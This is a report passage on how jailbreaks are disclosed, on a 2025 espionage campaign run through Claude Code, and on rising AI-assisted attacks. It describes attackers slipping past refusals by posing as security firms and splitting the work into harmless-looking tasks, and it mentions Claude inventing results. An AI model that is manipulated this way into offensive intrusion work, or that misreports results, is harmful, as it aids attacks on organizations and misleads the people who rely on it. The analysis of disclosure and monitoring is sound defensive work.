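Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that researchers who find jailbreaks face three obstacles. Many companies have no official channel for receiving reports. Those that do usually require a confidentiality agreement, which can prevent researchers from warning governments or other developers even after the jailbreak is fixed. The companies also grade the reports themselves, generally by unpublished criteria, and have an incentive to play down what they receive.

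Only OpenAI and Anthropic had a specific route for reporting jailbreaks when the article appeared in August 2026. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) excluded jailbreaks from their vulnerability programs. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Google says fixing such problems takes long-term work across several disciplines, so it relies on reporting tools inside its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried those tools and found no way to describe a jailbreak method, only a single bad answer.

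Publishing a working jailbreak before it is fixed would help attackers, so secrecy has a legitimate purpose. But cybersecurity researchers traditionally accept a delay of a few months, not permanent silence. Anthropic's new program for Fable 5 is closer to that tradition. Anyone can submit a hacking jailbreak without a confidentiality agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic. However, the program doesn't pay, and Anthropic's program for chemical and biological jailbreaks still forbids disclosure without consent.

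Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that the difference reflects the pressure on Anthropic after the suspension more than the severity of the risks. They propose an independent clearinghouse that would grade reports, notify every affected company and set a deadline for publication. It would also track how many jailbreaks researchers find and how long companies take to fix them.

### An espionage campaign that used Claude

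Jailbreak reports describe potential misuse, and the most detailed account of actual misuse is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). In mid-September 2025, the company detected a group using its coding tool, Claude Code, to break into computer networks, and it attributed the campaign to the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

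Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while a human spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the next step. The group mostly used standard open-source security tools, which Claude operated.

The attackers claimed to work for legitimate security firms and divided the operation into small technical tasks that each looked harmless alone. Claude had extensive training to refuse harmful requests, but it received the tasks without their real purpose. This illustrates Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that harm often depends on context the model lacks. Training Claude to recognize more languages or encodings would not have supplied that context.

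Monitoring across many requests eventually revealed the campaign, and Anthropic banned the accounts over the following ten days. By then, some of the intrusions had succeeded. Claude's errors also hindered the attackers, since it sometimes invented results or reported passwords that didn't work, but more accurate models would remove that obstacle.

Early attacks by other groups show similar flaws. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) describes a ransomware attack in which an AI agent rewrote its exploit code in 31 seconds. But the agent may have made up the bitcoin address for the ransom, and did not encrypt the victim's data in a recoverable way.

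### Cheap open models and resold access

A year after the espionage report, AI misuse had spread well beyond one group. On November 24, 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) announced that it had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks across several sectors since September (Johnson, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, 2026). *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the agency's explanation that attackers were combining automated hacking tools with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". Security teams had originally built such tools for red teaming.

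Developers cannot enforce any safeguards on open-weight models. Someone who buys resold access to a closed model still faces its refusals and classifiers, but bans are less effective because the account belongs to someone else.

Open models can be useful without matching the best closed ones. According to Lawfare, an independent evaluation of Kimi 2.5, an open-weight model from early 2026, found it competitive with leading models on structured security tasks but weaker at discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities. The attacks the NCSC observed relied on familiar weaknesses, and standard security practice could have prevented nearly all of them. The AI tools made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. They were also easy to detect, although the agency warned that later tools might not be.

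According to the NCSC, attacks increased even though the attackers' tools gave them no new kind of ability. This complicates using existing tools as a baseline for severity. Anthropic's scale counts a large gain in speed only if it goes beyond what attackers can already get elsewhere. Once cheap open models provide that speed, a jailbreak that offers the same speed scores low, even as the total harm grows.

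### What records of misuse leave out

Records of real misuse are good evidence that a particular method works outside a laboratory. They can also show which safeguard failed and which one eventually caught the attacker, but they are much weaker evidence of how common misuse is.

A company can report only the misuse that it detects. Anthropic continues to publish reports of misuse, and an index of cybersecurity reports lists 37 labels for tracked actors under Anthropic's September 2026 edition. The true number of such actors would be 74 if monitoring caught half of them, and 740 if it caught 5%. A company could estimate the share it catches by having red teamers run realistic mock campaigns through ordinary accounts and counting how many its monitoring detects.

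A rise in reported cases can mean more misuse or better detection. Information about misuse also arrives late. On November 3, Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had not yet seen exploitation increase in step with the surge in newly discovered vulnerabilities. Three weeks later, the NCSC described a rise in AI-assisted attacks that had begun in September. The two statements concern different things, but anyone relying on the earlier one could have concluded that attackers were not yet using AI much.

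Anthropic also had a stake in how readers understood the espionage campaign. Failing to prevent it was embarrassing, but detecting it supported the case for the company's safeguards. In its report, Anthropic argues that the abilities the attackers used also make Claude valuable to defenders. The account may still be accurate, but outsiders can't check the estimate of 80% to 90% without the underlying records. Anthropic also saw only the group's use of Claude, not any work the group did with other models.

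The NCSC doesn't sell AI models, so it lacks that conflict of interest. But it relies partly on organizations noticing and reporting attacks, and victims often can't tell which model the attacker used or whether another model had refused first. Attackers may have chosen open models because safeguards on closed ones stopped them, which would mean that safeguards work but push attackers elsewhere. Or they may have chosen open models simply because they were cheaper, which wouldn't be evidence about safeguards either way.

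Choosing between these explanations would require a comparison group, which neither the espionage report nor the NCSC's account has. The suspension of Fable 5 doesn't provide one, because attackers could still use Opus 4.8 and other companies' models during those 19 days. A developer could create a comparison group by gradually introducing a new classifier, starting with randomly chosen accounts, and comparing how much misuse its monitors later found in each group. Some accounts would go without the new classifier for a while, and the developer would also need to check whether blocked users had moved to another model.
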